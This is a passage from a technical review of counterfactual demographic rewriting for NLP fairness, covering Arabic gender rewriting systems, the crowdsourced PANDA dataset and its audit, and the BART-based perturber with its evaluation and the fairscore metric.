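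For this pair of phrases, the stereotyping gap was 3.7 with the original text and 2.0 with the program's rewrites. Swapping only the nouns gave a gap of 3.8 and made the model's grammar worse. The model then gave the incorrect "El ingeniera bueno" a higher log-probability (−27.1) than the correct "El ingeniero bueno" (−27.8).

Across the four languages, the program reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The abstract reports no loss of grammaticality, but the detailed results are more mixed. In every language except Hebrew, the program did less harm to grammar than the noun swap and sometimes improved on the original text. The test phrases contain only an article, a noun and an adjective, so they wouldn't reveal errors like the one with *escritor*.

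### Speaker and listener in Arabic

In Arabic, words can mark the gender of both the speaker and the listener. The English sentence "I am a doctor and you are a nurse" doesn't mark gender, but an Arabic translation must mark it for each person, and translation systems often make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. A single word can also carry two genders, because possessive pronouns attach to nouns. *Amīrukum* means "your prince" when addressed to men, and *amīratukunna* means "your princess" when addressed to women.

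Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2021), in *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*, built a set of parallel pairs from film and television subtitles. Professional linguists labelled the gender of the speaker and the listener in each sentence, then wrote a version for every other combination of genders. A sentence one man says to another, such as "I'm sorry, you're going to have to leave", therefore has three rewrites. The linguists left names unchanged and did not assume that couples are heterosexual. In "You are my husband", for example, the listener is masculine but the speaker's gender is unspecified.

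The linguists could change a word's form or replace it, but not add or remove words, so all the versions line up word by word and individual words can be labeled automatically. A word that is the same in every version has no gender to change, while one that changes only with the speaker's gender must refer to the speaker.

Of the 58,035 original sentences, 63.7% marked neither the speaker's nor the listener's gender, 30% marked only the listener's, 5.3% only the speaker's and 1.1% both. Masculine listeners were more than twice as common as feminine ones. Alhafni and colleagues balanced the corpus by also using the rewrites as inputs, which brought it to 80,326 sentences. *Dolphin* (Nagoudi, El-Shangiti and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for Arabic text generation, has since used the corpus for one of its tasks.

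The linguists' rewrites introduced 27,596 new gender-specific words. Of these, 26,728 (96.9%) were reinflections, where the old and new words share a lemma, like *wālid* ("father") and *wālida* ("mother"). The other 868 (3.1%) were different words, like *akh* ("brother") and *ukht* ("sister"). A program with good rules for Arabic inflection could therefore produce nearly all of the new words if it could identify which words to change.

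### A system in three stages

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, trained a system on this corpus. Suppose that it has to rewrite "Really glad to know you, ladies", which a woman is saying, so that a man is speaking to men. Three Arabic words change. *Saʿīda* ("glad") becomes *saʿīd*, the ending that means "you" changes from *-kunna* to *-kum*, and *sayyidāt* ("ladies") becomes *sāda* ("gentlemen"). The system does this in three stages:

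1. A language model labels each word with the gender of its base and of any attached pronoun, and with whether each refers to the speaker or the listener.
2. The system rewrites every word whose label conflicts with the target. It first looks the word up in a table built from the training data. If the word isn't there, a rule-based generator produces the new form. If the generator doesn't recognise the word either, a small neural network spells out the new form letter by letter.
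3. Stage 2 can produce several possible forms of a word, so another language model ranks the resulting sentences. It hides each piece of a sentence in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that it gives to the hidden pieces.

### Scoring the edits

BLEU, a common score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference rewrite. It is a poor measure here because about 90% of the words in the corpus have no gender to change, so returning every sentence unchanged scores 89.36 out of 100.

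Alhafni and colleagues therefore rely mainly on MaxMatch, a scorer from grammatical error correction that compares edits. It lists the edits that turn the input into the system's output, choosing the list that best matches the reference's edits. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that are also in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. The two combine into a single score:

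$$F_{0.5} = \frac{(1 + 0.5^2)\,P R}{0.5^2 P + R}$$

An unchanged copy has a recall of 0, so its F0.5 is also 0.

This formula gives precision more weight than recall. Suppose a system changes "glad" and "you" correctly in the example but leaves "ladies" as it is. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F0.5 is 0.91. If it makes all three changes and one needless edit, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 1, so its F0.5 is 0.79. With equal weights, the first output would score 0.80 and the second 0.86. Favoring precision makes sense for correcting an essay, where a false correction is worse than a missed mistake. It seems less suitable for demographic rewriting, because the output that scores 0.91 addresses the same people as both men and women.

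The table shows the results on the development data. Every system with an identification stage also uses the ranking stage.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the whole task | 79.0 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Identification, then lookup table only | 88.2 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| Identification, then rules only | 84.5 | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| Identification, then neural network only | 84.6 | 73.3 | 82.1 |
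| Identification, then lookup table and rules | 88.6 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Identification, then all three | 88.5 | 86.7 | 88.1 |

On the test data, the full system reached 88.2, or 88.4 after extra training on 800,000 sentences that it had rewritten itself.

About 5.5% of the best system's outputs on the development data contained an error. The identification stage caused 67.3% of these errors, even though it labelled 98.9% of words correctly. Rewriting caused 18.1% and ranking 14.6%. The system made 928 errors when the target listener was feminine and 547 when masculine.

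### The 2022 competition

Alhafni, Habash and colleagues (2022), in *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting*, ran a competition with 5,000 new test sentences and added the rewrites of those sentences as further inputs. Two annotators wrote identical rewrites for 96.2% of a sample of 500, so the corpus rules usually allow only one right answer. None of the five teams beat the existing three-stage system, and their ranking depended heavily on punctuation.

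| System | How it rewrites | F0.5 | F0.5 without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing three-stage system | Rewrites only the words it identified | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| Cairo Team | Rewrites the sentence, then keeps changes only to identified words | 75.4 | 83.8 |
| Qaddoumi | Converts the text to Latin letters and rewrites it with an English grammar model | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| UDEL-NLP | Rewrites the sentence with an Arabic model | 59.1 | 70.2 |
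| CasaNLP | Marks the identified words, then rewrites the sentence | 55.5 | 87.0 |
| Distinguishers | Rewrites each identified word alone with a neural network | 20.5 | 20.4 |

CasaNLP's system changed most of the words it needed to but handled punctuation badly. A model that writes out the whole sentence has to reproduce every comma, and each one it gets wrong is scored as an unnecessary edit. A missing comma hardly matters in training data, but it could affect the result of a fairness test.

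### Which parts to learn

The results suggest that learning helps most in deciding which words to change. Adding the neural word rewriter to the Arabic system's lookup table and rules raised the score by only 0.1. In Spanish and Hebrew, the handwritten agreement rules were usually right when they applied, but they missed about half or more of the necessary changes. Learning the link scores raised recall by 22 points in both languages and lowered precision by only two to four.

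The competition mostly fits this pattern. With punctuation removed, Qaddoumi and UDEL-NLP, which had no separate identification stage, still scored well below Cairo Team and CasaNLP, which had one. But the systems also differed in other ways, and Distinguishers came last even though it used the same identification model as CasaNLP. It isn't clear why Distinguishers' word rewriter did so badly, given that the neural rewriter in the three-stage system scored 82 on its own.

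Rules that only compare spellings are weaker than rules that use a parser or a morphological generator. *EuroGEST* (2025), a dataset for measuring gender stereotypes in multilingual models, used a simple spelling rule to find pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. The rule missed pairs in which several words or a long suffix marked the gender, and it accepted some false pairs.

### Large language models

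A large language model could do the whole job from a single instruction, but no 2025 or 2026 model seems to have a published score on the Arabic corpus. *GPTAraEval* (Khondaker, Nagoudi and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 200 examples of Arabic text rewriting, ChatGPT reached a BLEU score of at most 62.6, while a smaller Arabic model trained on the task reached 99.6. The ChatGPT version tested was GPT-3.5, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

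Recent work covers parts of the task. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* uses language models to find words that refer to people in Spanish and Valencian text and classify their gender, much as the first stage of the Arabic system does. *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2026) trained models to name the gendered people and grammatical clues in a sentence before translating it, which raised gender accuracy in English-to-Spanish translation by 15 percentage points. Although this was translation rather than rewriting, the gain suggests that a separate step to identify gender is useful even for models that can work without one.

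Language models can also default to one gender. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested chose masculine forms when the English was ambiguous, while one often chose feminine forms. The default may matter less in rewriting, where the instruction specifies the target gender, but a model could still revert to it partway through a sentence. Anyone checking an Arabic rewriter should therefore test masculine and feminine targets separately.

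## PANDA: how 98,583 human rewrites were collected and audited

The linguists who built the Arabic corpus worked under rules that usually left one right answer. Rewriting English text to change race, age or a person's name allows much more choice, and Qian and colleagues left that choice to crowdworkers. Their dataset is called PANDA (Perturbation Augmentation NLP Dataset). It contains 98,583 parallel pairs, which they used to train a learned rewriter. The pairs cover three axes:

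| Axis | Share of rewrites | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 70.0% | man; woman; non-binary or underspecified |
| Race and ethnicity | 14.7% | Asian; Black; white; Latino or Hispanic; Native American, including Alaska Native; Pacific Islander, including Hawaiian |
| Age | 14.6% | child (under 18); young (18–44); middle-aged (45–64); senior (65 and over); adult of unspecified age |

Gender dominates because English pronouns mark it and appear in almost every passage about a person. The last age attribute exists because words like *father* show that someone is an adult without saying how old.

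Qian and colleagues kept the target attributes roughly balanced within each axis. Exact balance would give about 23,000 rewrites for each gender attribute but only 2,400 for each racial one. PANDA therefore has around ten times as many training examples that change someone into a woman as examples that change someone into an Asian person.

### Finding text to rewrite

The original texts come from Wikipedia, a collection of novels called BookCorpus, and datasets for tasks such as textual entailment and question answering. Qian and colleagues wanted texts with permissive licences and a mixture of styles and lengths.

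Most passages in such sources don't mention anyone's gender, race or age, and paying people to read them all would have wasted a lot of money, so a program ranked the passages by a "perturbability" score, using a list of 785 demographic terms. The score depends on the overlap s ∩ D, where s is the passage and D is the set of listed terms for an axis, such as gender or age. In "She cooks dinner for her young family", the overlap would be *she* and *her* for gender and *young* for age. A passage with no listed terms would rank at the bottom.

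Qian and colleagues say that this step favoured precision over recall, but they also say they accepted a fairly high rate of false positives, which means low precision. The false positives did little damage because workers checked every passage afterwards. The passages the program missed are a bigger problem because no worker saw them. People can express age in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago", and a passage that uses none of the 785 terms had little chance of getting into PANDA.

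### Three workers for each rewrite

Each passage went through three stages, with a different worker at each:

1. The first worker marks the words that reveal gender, race or age, or answers that there aren't any. This removes most of the program's false positives.
2. The second worker picks an attribute for each marked word from a drop-down menu. In "She cooks dinner for her young family every night in his house", *she* and *her* would be "woman" and *his* would be "man".
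3. The third worker gets the passage, one highlighted word and a target attribute, and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible.

Qian and colleagues illustrate the third stage with the sentence "king james had a daughter of his second wife, a girl named Cearo". The highlighted word is *king* and the target is "woman". The worker has to change every reference to the king, including his name if appropriate, but not those to the wife or the daughter. A faithful rewrite would begin something like "queen jane had a daughter of her second wife".

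The second stage makes the third one easier, because a *his* labelled "man" can't refer to someone labelled "woman". But the menu records only attributes, so if a passage mentions two women, all their pronouns get the same label, and the third worker has to figure out which woman each *her* refers to.

Qian and colleagues recruited 524 English-speaking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected the data over five months. Workers had to qualify separately for each stage. The researchers also monitored their work and put 163 of the best on an allow-list for harder passages, such as long extracts from Wikipedia. Those 163 workers produced 68,524 of the pairs (69.5%), so PANDA mostly reflects the habits of a fairly small group.

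### Why 95% agreement means little

Qian and colleagues collected several rewrites of some texts, all premises from textual entailment data, and measured how well the rewrites agreed. On average, 73.65% of a text's rewrites exactly matched the most common version. When they compared the rewrites word by word, an average of 94.84% had the most common word at a given position. They conclude that workers vary little in how they rewrite.

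The word-by-word figure would be high almost regardless of what the workers did. Suppose two workers rewrite a 20-word sentence in which two words have to change, and they choose different replacements for both. The 18 copied words score 100%. At each of the other two positions, one of the two workers has the "most common" word, so the position scores 50%. The average is (18 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 20 = 95%, even though the workers disagreed about every word they changed.

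The same measure can also understate how similar two rewrites are. If one worker writes "a man" and the other writes "an old man", all the later words are one position apart and hardly any match.

Copied words can't inflate the figure for whole rewrites in this way, but two workers whose rewrites differ still score 50%. If every text had exactly two rewrites, an average of 73.65% would mean the two were identical only 47% of the time.

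The usual remedy is to correct for the agreement expected by chance. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, describe how to do this for free text with a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\hat{D}_o}{\hat{D}_e}$$

Here D̂ₒ is the average distance between two people's versions of the same text, and D̂ₑ is the average distance between versions of different texts. Alpha makes sense for translation, where people have to produce all the wording themselves, but it wouldn't help much with PANDA. Two workers who start from the same English sentence will produce similar versions even if neither does the task, so alpha would also be close to 1. Counting only the positions where at least one worker changed the original would be more informative. In the 20-word example,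 that would give 50%, the lowest score two workers can get.

Low agreement wouldn't necessarily mean bad work, because two different rewrites can both be right. *Queen Victoria* can become *King Victor* or *King Jacob*, and a rewrite can refer to a non-binary person as *they*, *xe* or *ze*.

High agreement doesn't show the rewrites are right, either, since two workers who overlook the same pronoun agree perfectly. Braylan and colleagues describe a common practice of checking agreement first, then inspecting a sample to see whether workers did what the researchers wanted.

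### The expert audit

Qian and colleagues had four experts inspect a random sample of 300 pairs, two to each pair. The experts tagged five kinds of problem, and a pair counted as having a problem if either expert tagged it, which gives the highest possible percentages.

The paper also reports how often the two experts agreed on each tag, so we can work out how often both used it. For example, at least one expert tagged a change of fact in 134 pairs (44.7%). The experts disagreed on this tag in 78 pairs (26%), so both used it in the remaining 56 (18.7%). For each problem, the table shows how often at least one expert used the tag and how often both did.

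| Problem | Either expert | Both experts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of fact | 44.7% | 18.7% | Queen Victoria becomes King Victor |
| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | 9.7% | The target is "man", but the worker changes *she* to *they* |
| Wrong word marked in the first stage | 18.7% | 6.7% | A worker marks *questions* as a word that reveals gender |
| Typo or unnatural text | 18.0% | 5.3% | "what he was going to do" becomes "what there were going to do" |
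| Wrongly left unchanged | 3.7% | 0.3% | A two-year-old who should become an adult is still two |

The experts agreed on the last tag for 96.7% of pairs, but only because the problem is rare. At least one expert applied the tag to 11 pairs, and both applied it to the same pair once.

Changes of fact are the most frequent problem but the least worrying for training data, because they mostly result from the method and a careful worker would produce them too. The 25.7% rate of incomplete or incorrect rewrites is a better guide to quality. With a sample of 300, the true rate under the same counting rule is probably between 21% and 31%.

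The most common fault of this kind was a missed pronoun in a long coreference chain. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a pronoun belongs to the chain. In "he saw his cat", "his" could refer to "he" or to someone else. The tag also covers changes to words outside the chain, but most of those changes corrected typos in the original, such as a missing capital letter.

The third worker often caught wrongly marked words, but some errors got through. The book title *Invisible Victims* became "Invisible Young (18-44)", apparently because someone had marked *victims* as an age word and the third worker typed in the name of the target attribute. Another worker replaced *father* with "non-birthing parent", which is grammatical but out of place in a story about a girl's tenth birthday.

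The percentages add up to more than 100, so some pairs have more than one problem. Qian and colleagues don't report how many have none, but the figures imply that between 34% and 74% of pairs do, ignoring changes of fact.

Qian and colleagues point out that a model still learns to change the other pronouns from a pair in which one was missed. But in a fairness test, even a typo can matter if it is more common in text about some groups. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in another set of prompts, about decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. The unfinished article "a(n)" appeared in 27% of the prompts about men, 33% of those about women and 47% of those about non-binary people. A prompt about a 60-year-old military recruit called the recruit "young" in some versions and "elderly"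 in others. If a model responds differently to these versions, the cause could be the wording rather than the person's gender or race. PANDA's audit doesn't break down typos by attribute, so anyone using the pairs as a fairness test would need to check this first.

### Names

Workers disagreed about whether a name already expresses the target attribute. When asked to make *Malcolm* African American, some left the name alone because Malcolm might already be Black, while others assumed he wasn't and changed it. Qian and colleagues accepted both answers, so a model trained on PANDA may learn to keep a name in one passage and replace it in another without any basis in the text.

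It is hard to see how the workers could have done better. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that names are weak evidence of gender and race. They cite a study that compared software's guesses about these attributes with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The race classifiers were wrong for 55–75% of people who identify as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but for less than 10% of those who identify as white, Chinese or Korean.

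However, Gautam and colleagues note that some names may be better evidence of how other people perceive someone. Perception is arguably what matters for augmentation, which is meant to change the associations in a text, not to describe a real Malcolm correctly. By this standard, a worker should keep the name only if most readers would already take Malcolm to be Black. Qian and colleagues instead suggest replacing names by rule after the workers finish, so that the workers' assumptions no longer affect the names.

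### "Non-binary or underspecified"

PANDA uses a single attribute for non-binary people and people whose gender the text doesn't specify. Qian and colleagues recognize the difference but merged the two groups because English often doesn't distinguish them. In "every teacher loves their students", the teachers could be non-binary, or the speaker might not know their genders or think them relevant.

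The pronoun *they* can also make it unclear how many people are meant. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022), the announcement of PANDA's release, gives "They like their grandma" as a rewrite of "He likes his grandma". The rewrite could equally be about several grandchildren. Sometimes another word makes the number clear. In one PANDA pair, someone presses a dagger "against their throat", and the singular *throat* shows that *their* refers to one person.

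Merging non-binary and unknown gender into one category makes the workers' task easier, but it makes attribute transfer impossible to check properly. A rewrite that only removes references to a woman's gender meets the instruction as well as one that makes her non-binary. Someone who wants more non-binary people in their training data could end up mostly with people of unknown gender.

Workers also asked what to do about body parts when a rewrite changes a person's gender. The procedure leaves the body parts unchanged, and Qian and colleagues kept these examples to include transgender people. They say such cases are rare.

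### Nationality and race

Workers often marked a nationality as a race. One marked *Australian* in a film review that compares a story set in Tunisia with "its Australian counterpart". Changing *Australian* to *Black* would assume that nobody is both Australian and Black, and would remove the nationality, which should have stayed. In a passage about the 1314 Battle of Bannockburn, a worker marked *Scots*, and the target was African American.

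Other datasets share this kind of error with PANDA. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies inconsistent and invalid changes of social group as a central weakness of datasets for measuring bias.

The categories cause some of the trouble. The US census counts people of Arab descent as white, which many people dispute. A worker who followed the census strictly would change nothing when asked to rewrite an Arab man as white. The categories also come from one country, while the texts describe people from around the world and from many centuries.

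### The 43 deleted examples

Some rewrites were offensive in ways the originals weren't. "White-trash" became "black-trash", which is a new slur, and "white supremacy" became "cherokee supremacy", which casts a historically oppressed group as the oppressor.

Qian and colleagues first searched for harmful examples with an automatic toxicity classifier, but it mostly flagged good rewrites of passages with explicit themes, such as one in which a character removes a hood to reveal a bloody face. They then reviewed the changed noun phrases by hand, picked out 50 harmful ones and deleted the 43 examples that contained them, about 0.04% of the dataset. They expect that other harmful examples remain.

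A stricter first stage could have prevented many of these cases. In "white supremacy", *white* is part of the name of an ideology, so there is no person whose race a worker could change. Deleting phrases also can't catch a passage that tells a harmful story in harmless phrases.

### Who wrote the rewrites

Qian and colleagues invited workers to give their race, gender and age. Of the 98,583 rewrites, 38.4% came from people who identified only as white, 7.0% from Hispanic or Latino people, 2.3% from Black people, and 2.1% each from Native American and Asian people. For 47.0%, the worker did not answer. White people wrote about 73% of the rewrites with an answer, and Black people about 4%. The split between women and men was much more even, at 53% and 46%. The median age was 36.

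The missing answers make these figures unreliable, and the paper is confusing about them. It says only 4.4% of workers declined to give their race. If that is correct, about 23 people wrote nearly half the dataset, or roughly 2,000 rewrites each. That is possible over five months, but the 4.4% could be a mistake. Most of the missing answers (42,420 of 46,350) come from workers on the allow-list, who wrote the hardest passages and had the most influence.

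A skewed group of workers might produce worse rewrites when the target is a demographic group they don't belong to, for instance by using terms its members dislike. Some workers wrote *Blacks* as a noun, although Qian and colleagues encouraged them to follow the National Association of Black Journalists, which recommends "Black people". The workers might also share assumptions that none of them notice. Braylan and colleagues warn that a homogeneous group can agree with one another and still miss problems that a more diverse group would see, in which case the agreement figures would not reveal those problems.

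Qian and colleagues report few problems of the first kind, but they describe this as anecdotal. Their audit of 300 pairs was too small to settle the question. If those pairs match the dataset as a whole, only about seven were by workers who said they were Black, far too few to compare error rates.

A more representative group is possible on a smaller scale. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had 257 people, drawn from a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race, rewrite emails to be more polite. They produced 2,346 emails, about nine each. At that rate, a dataset the size of PANDA would need over 10,000 people. It would be cheaper to keep the existing pairs and have a representative group check a few thousand of them, with extra checks on the rewrites about race, where the workers' backgrounds were most uneven.

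## The perturber: a model trained on human rewrites and compared with rule-based tools

Qian and colleagues built a rewriting model, which they call the perturber, by further training BART on the human rewrites in PANDA. BART is a sequence-to-sequence model that had already learned to restore damaged text. The perturber has 406 million parameters, and the extra training took about four hours on eight graphics processors. It dates from 2022 and is very small by current standards.

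### What goes in and what comes out

The input consists of the chosen word, the target attribute, a separator and the text. The probability of each output word depends on this input and the words before it, so one text can have many rewrites.

In one sample from the model card for the public version, Meta's *The Perturber*, the chosen word is *Alice*, the target is "man", and the text is "To her girlfriend Jen, Alice was a doting mother, loving girlfriend and talented actress." The output is "To his girlfriend Jen, Alan was a doting father, loving partner and talented actor." The model keeps the first *girlfriend*, which refers to Jen, and changes the second, which refers to Alice. A word list would have to treat both the same way. However, *boyfriend* would have been a closer match than *partner*.

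Another sample changes "Asian" to "Black" in "The Asian students association often hosted anime nights and boba events" and leaves the rest unchanged. This is right for augmentation, which is meant to break the link between groups and details like anime and boba. Meta presumably picked samples that came out well. Meta trained the public version separately from the paper's, with the same settings but different software, so the paper's scores may not apply to it exactly.

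One weakness is that the model gets the chosen word but not its position. In "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", the first *her* refers to the woman doing the kissing and the second to her friend, so if the chosen word is *her*, the input doesn't show which woman to change. The PANDA workers didn't have this problem because they saw the word highlighted in the text.

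For tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, Qian and colleagues join the texts before rewriting and separate them afterwards, so the model can change a name consistently in both. In one pair from a textual entailment dataset, the footballer Lee Trundle becomes Lisa Trundle in both sentences.

The model uses greedy decoding, taking the most probable word at each step and never going back. The usual alternative, beam search, keeps several unfinished outputs and picks the best one at the end. Qian and colleagues were surprised to find that greedy decoding worked just as well. This is probably because most steps only copy a word from the original, so there is rarely a close second choice.

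The researchers chose BART over T5, another sequence-to-sequence model, because T5 was 16 times slower in their set-up, though it scored slightly better on some measures. Speed mattered because they wanted to rewrite 160 gigabytes of text, or more than 100 million passages of 256 tokens.

### A word list still picks the word

The perturber doesn't look for people to rewrite. To rewrite a corpus, a separate program goes through these steps for each passage:

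1. Find every word that is on a list of demographic terms.
2. Pair each of these words with every attribute on the same axis except its current one.
3. Draw one of the pairs at random, with equal probability.
4. Give the perturber the passage, the word and the target attribute, and replace the passage with the output.

Take "She told her father" and the gender axis. The listed words are *she*, *her* and *father*, and each has two possible targets, which makes six pairs. Four of them change the woman and two change her father, simply because the sentence has more words for her. (For small datasets, Qian and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that race would come up often enough.)

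Because the target always differs from the current attribute, the procedure doesn't produce an even balance. Suppose a corpus has 100 passages, each about one person, with 70 men and 30 women. Half of the men become women, half of the women become men, and everyone else becomes non-binary or underspecified. The new corpus has 15 men, 35 women and 50 non-binary or underspecified people. Real passages often mention several people, and only one of them changes, so the actual shift is smaller. Someone who wants equal numbers of each would have to choose the targets differently.

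The word list also limits the perturber, because the program leaves a passage unchanged if it finds no listed word there.

The opposite error, changing text that should stay the same, may be worse. PANDA's workers had filtered out most passages with nothing to change, so the model was trained on few examples where the correct output was an exact copy. Nobody does this filtering when the model rewrites a corpus. One of the published rewrites changes "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" to "How many women lived in Warsaw in 1939?", which is a different question. The model apparently treated *people* as a word for someone of unspecified gender.

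### Scores against two rule-based tools

Qian and colleagues compared the perturber with two existing tools on texts with human rewrites. In the table, ROUGE-2, like BLEU, measures shared word sequences, and edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the human rewrite.

| System | BLEU (higher is better) | ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | Edit distance in words (lower is better) |
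|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

The perturber does best on all three measures. For the sentence about the kiss, for example, it wrote "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her", which changes one person's gender and keeps the friend's. AugLy changed every *her* to *him*, which is ungrammatical in one place and changes the friend's gender in the other. TextFlint returned the sentence unchanged.

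The comparison favours the perturber, though, partly because the human rewrites used as references follow the same instructions as its training data. The perturber could learn the workers' habits, such as when to replace a name, from thousands of examples that the other tools never used.

The other tools also lack functions for much of the task. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) describes a library of over 100 ways to alter images, audio, video and text, mostly modelled on what people do to posts online. According to the library's documentation, its function for gendered words swaps words using a list and has no setting for a target person. The documentation credits the original logic to Adina Williams, who is also one of the perturber's creators. By default, the function gives each word only a 0.3 probability of changing, and Qian and colleagues don't report which setting they used.

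They also don't report the size of the test set or its split between gender, race and age. If it resembles PANDA, about 29% of the references change race or age, and about 23% change someone's gender to non-binary or underspecified. A tool that only swaps male and female words could then not correctly rewrite about half of the texts.

TextFlint is an even weaker baseline. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) present it in *TextFlint* as a toolkit for testing how well language software handles altered text. Its function for social bias turns "Marry loves NLP and so does Ann" into "Tom loves NLP and so does Jack". Its documentation lists two settings for this function, one for names and one for places, and neither covers pronouns. Qian and colleagues don't say which function they used, but if it was this one, that would explain why the sentence about the kiss came back unchanged.

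Qian and colleagues don't report what an unchanged copy of each text would score, which matters because a copy scored 89.36 on the Arabic corpus. If TextFlint mostly returned copies, a copy would score close to TextFlint's 72.3. The perturber would then have covered about half of the distance from a copy to a perfect match, and AugLy about 30%. But TextFlint may also have changed names or places that it should have left alone. A copy would then score higher than 72.3, and the perturber's gain over a copy would be smaller.

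A fairer comparison would have used a gender-swapping program with part-of-speech tags and paired names, tested only on changes between men and women. That program would have written "his friends cheek" correctly, although it would still have changed the friend's gender. My guess is that the perturber would still do better, but by a smaller margin and mainly on passages with several people.

Agreement between human rewrites gives a rough upper limit for the perturber's scores. When several workers rewrote the same text, their versions had an average BLEU of 92.85 and ROUGE-2 of 89.92 against each other. The perturber scores 6 points lower on BLEU and 1 point higher on ROUGE-2. But the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the workers' scores come only from premises in textual entailment data, which are usually short.

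Qian and colleagues also cite the passage about Queen Victoria as evidence that the model can handle complex text. The model's output is identical to the human rewrite, including the invented name King Victor and the spelling changes from *prescence* to *presence* and *sympathised* to *sympathized*. It seems more likely that the passage was in the training data than that the model made all these choices independently, so the example shows little about how the model handles new text.

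### Averages that hide the difficult words

The paper also reports a perplexity of 1.06 on held-out pairs, which means that the model typically gave the correct next word a probability of about 94%. This result is less impressive than it looks. Qian and colleagues note that the perplexity is probably low because most words are only copied from the original text.

*Perturbers*, a later software library from FairNLP, contains two smaller models trained on PANDA. Its latest version dates from March 2024 (PyPI, 2024). FairNLP measured perplexity on all words and then on the changed words alone, which shows how much the copied words affect the result. The last column gives the BLEU score of the output against the original text.

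| Model | Perplexity, all words | Perplexity, changed words | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 1.076 | 4.079 | 0.822 |
| 139 million parameters | 1.058 | 2.769 | 0.794 |

Over all words, the two models look almost the same. On the changed words, the typical probability of the worker's word is about 25% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. Several replacements can be right, so these figures don't mean that the models are wrong most of the time. If a worker changed *Jack* to *Jackie*, any probability the model gives to *Jane* lowers its score, even though *Jane* could also be right. FairNLP has no equivalent figure for the original perturber, which is about three times the size of the larger model and presumably does better.

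The other figure is a BLEU score of 88.0, which Qian and colleagues measured against the original text rather than the human rewrite. A program that changed nothing would score 100, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. In FairNLP's results, for example, the smaller model has the higher BLEU, most likely because it misses more of the words it should change.

### Do the labels survive?

Qian and colleagues used the perturber on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They assumed that the original label would still be correct for each rewrite. To check this, they asked one expert to label 25 random rewrites from each of five tasks.

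| Task | What the label records | Expert agreed with the original label |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 25 of 25 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 25 of 25 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 25 of 25 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 21 of 25 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 20 of 25 |
| Total | | 116 of 125 |

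The expert disagreed with nine labels, or 7.2%. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 4% to 13%. Even a task with a perfect score could have a true failure rate above 10%.

It isn't clear how many of the nine disagreements were caused by rewriting, because the expert didn't label the originals. Some of the original labels were already wrong. One QNLI question is about when Alexander Dyce left his books to a museum, but the sentence that supposedly answers it is about books from John Forster. The perturber only changed *John* to *Jay*. Qian and colleagues attribute the QQP disagreements to the large amount of sexual content, where changing gender altered the meaning more drastically.

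The check can't rule out rare cases in which a correct rewrite changes the label. Suppose the program rewrites the earlier pair "John saw his aunt" and "John saw his uncle", and chooses the word *aunt* and the target "man". The aunt's coreference chain contains only that word, so the perturber should change only *aunt* to *uncle*. The two sentences are then identical, and the old label is wrong.

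A plain word list would have kept the label here. It would have changed *aunt* to *uncle* in the first sentence and *uncle* to *aunt* in the second, so the two would still differ. Changing one person at a time is more faithful to the instruction, but it can destroy a contrast that the label depends on. The same could happen with a real pair in QQP that includes the question "Do women cheat more than men?" The published rewrite changes *women* to *middle-aged women*. If the program had drawn the target "man" instead, a faithful rewrite would have been "Do men cheat more than men?"

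Hate speech raises a different problem because definitions of it vary. Some count a comment as hateful only if it targets a minoritised group, so changing a hateful comment about women into one about men can make the label false. Under definitions that cover any legally protected category, such as sex, the label would stay true. Whether the label survives the rewrite therefore depends on the dataset's definition, which Qian and colleagues advise researchers to consider before using their method on such data. They also cite a study in which training on counterfactual examples made hate speech detectors more likely to flag harmless mentions of identity groups.

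### The fairscore

The *fairscore* is the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the perturber rewrites the input. If X is the set of rewritten test examples, f(x) is the classifier's answer to an original and f(x̃) is its answer to the rewrite, then

$$\text{fairscore}(f) = 100 \times \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}$$

A lower score is meant to indicate a fairer classifier. *Dynaboard* (2021), a paper on a platform for evaluating models, had already measured the reverse, the percentage of predictions that stay the same, to test how typing errors affect models' predictions.

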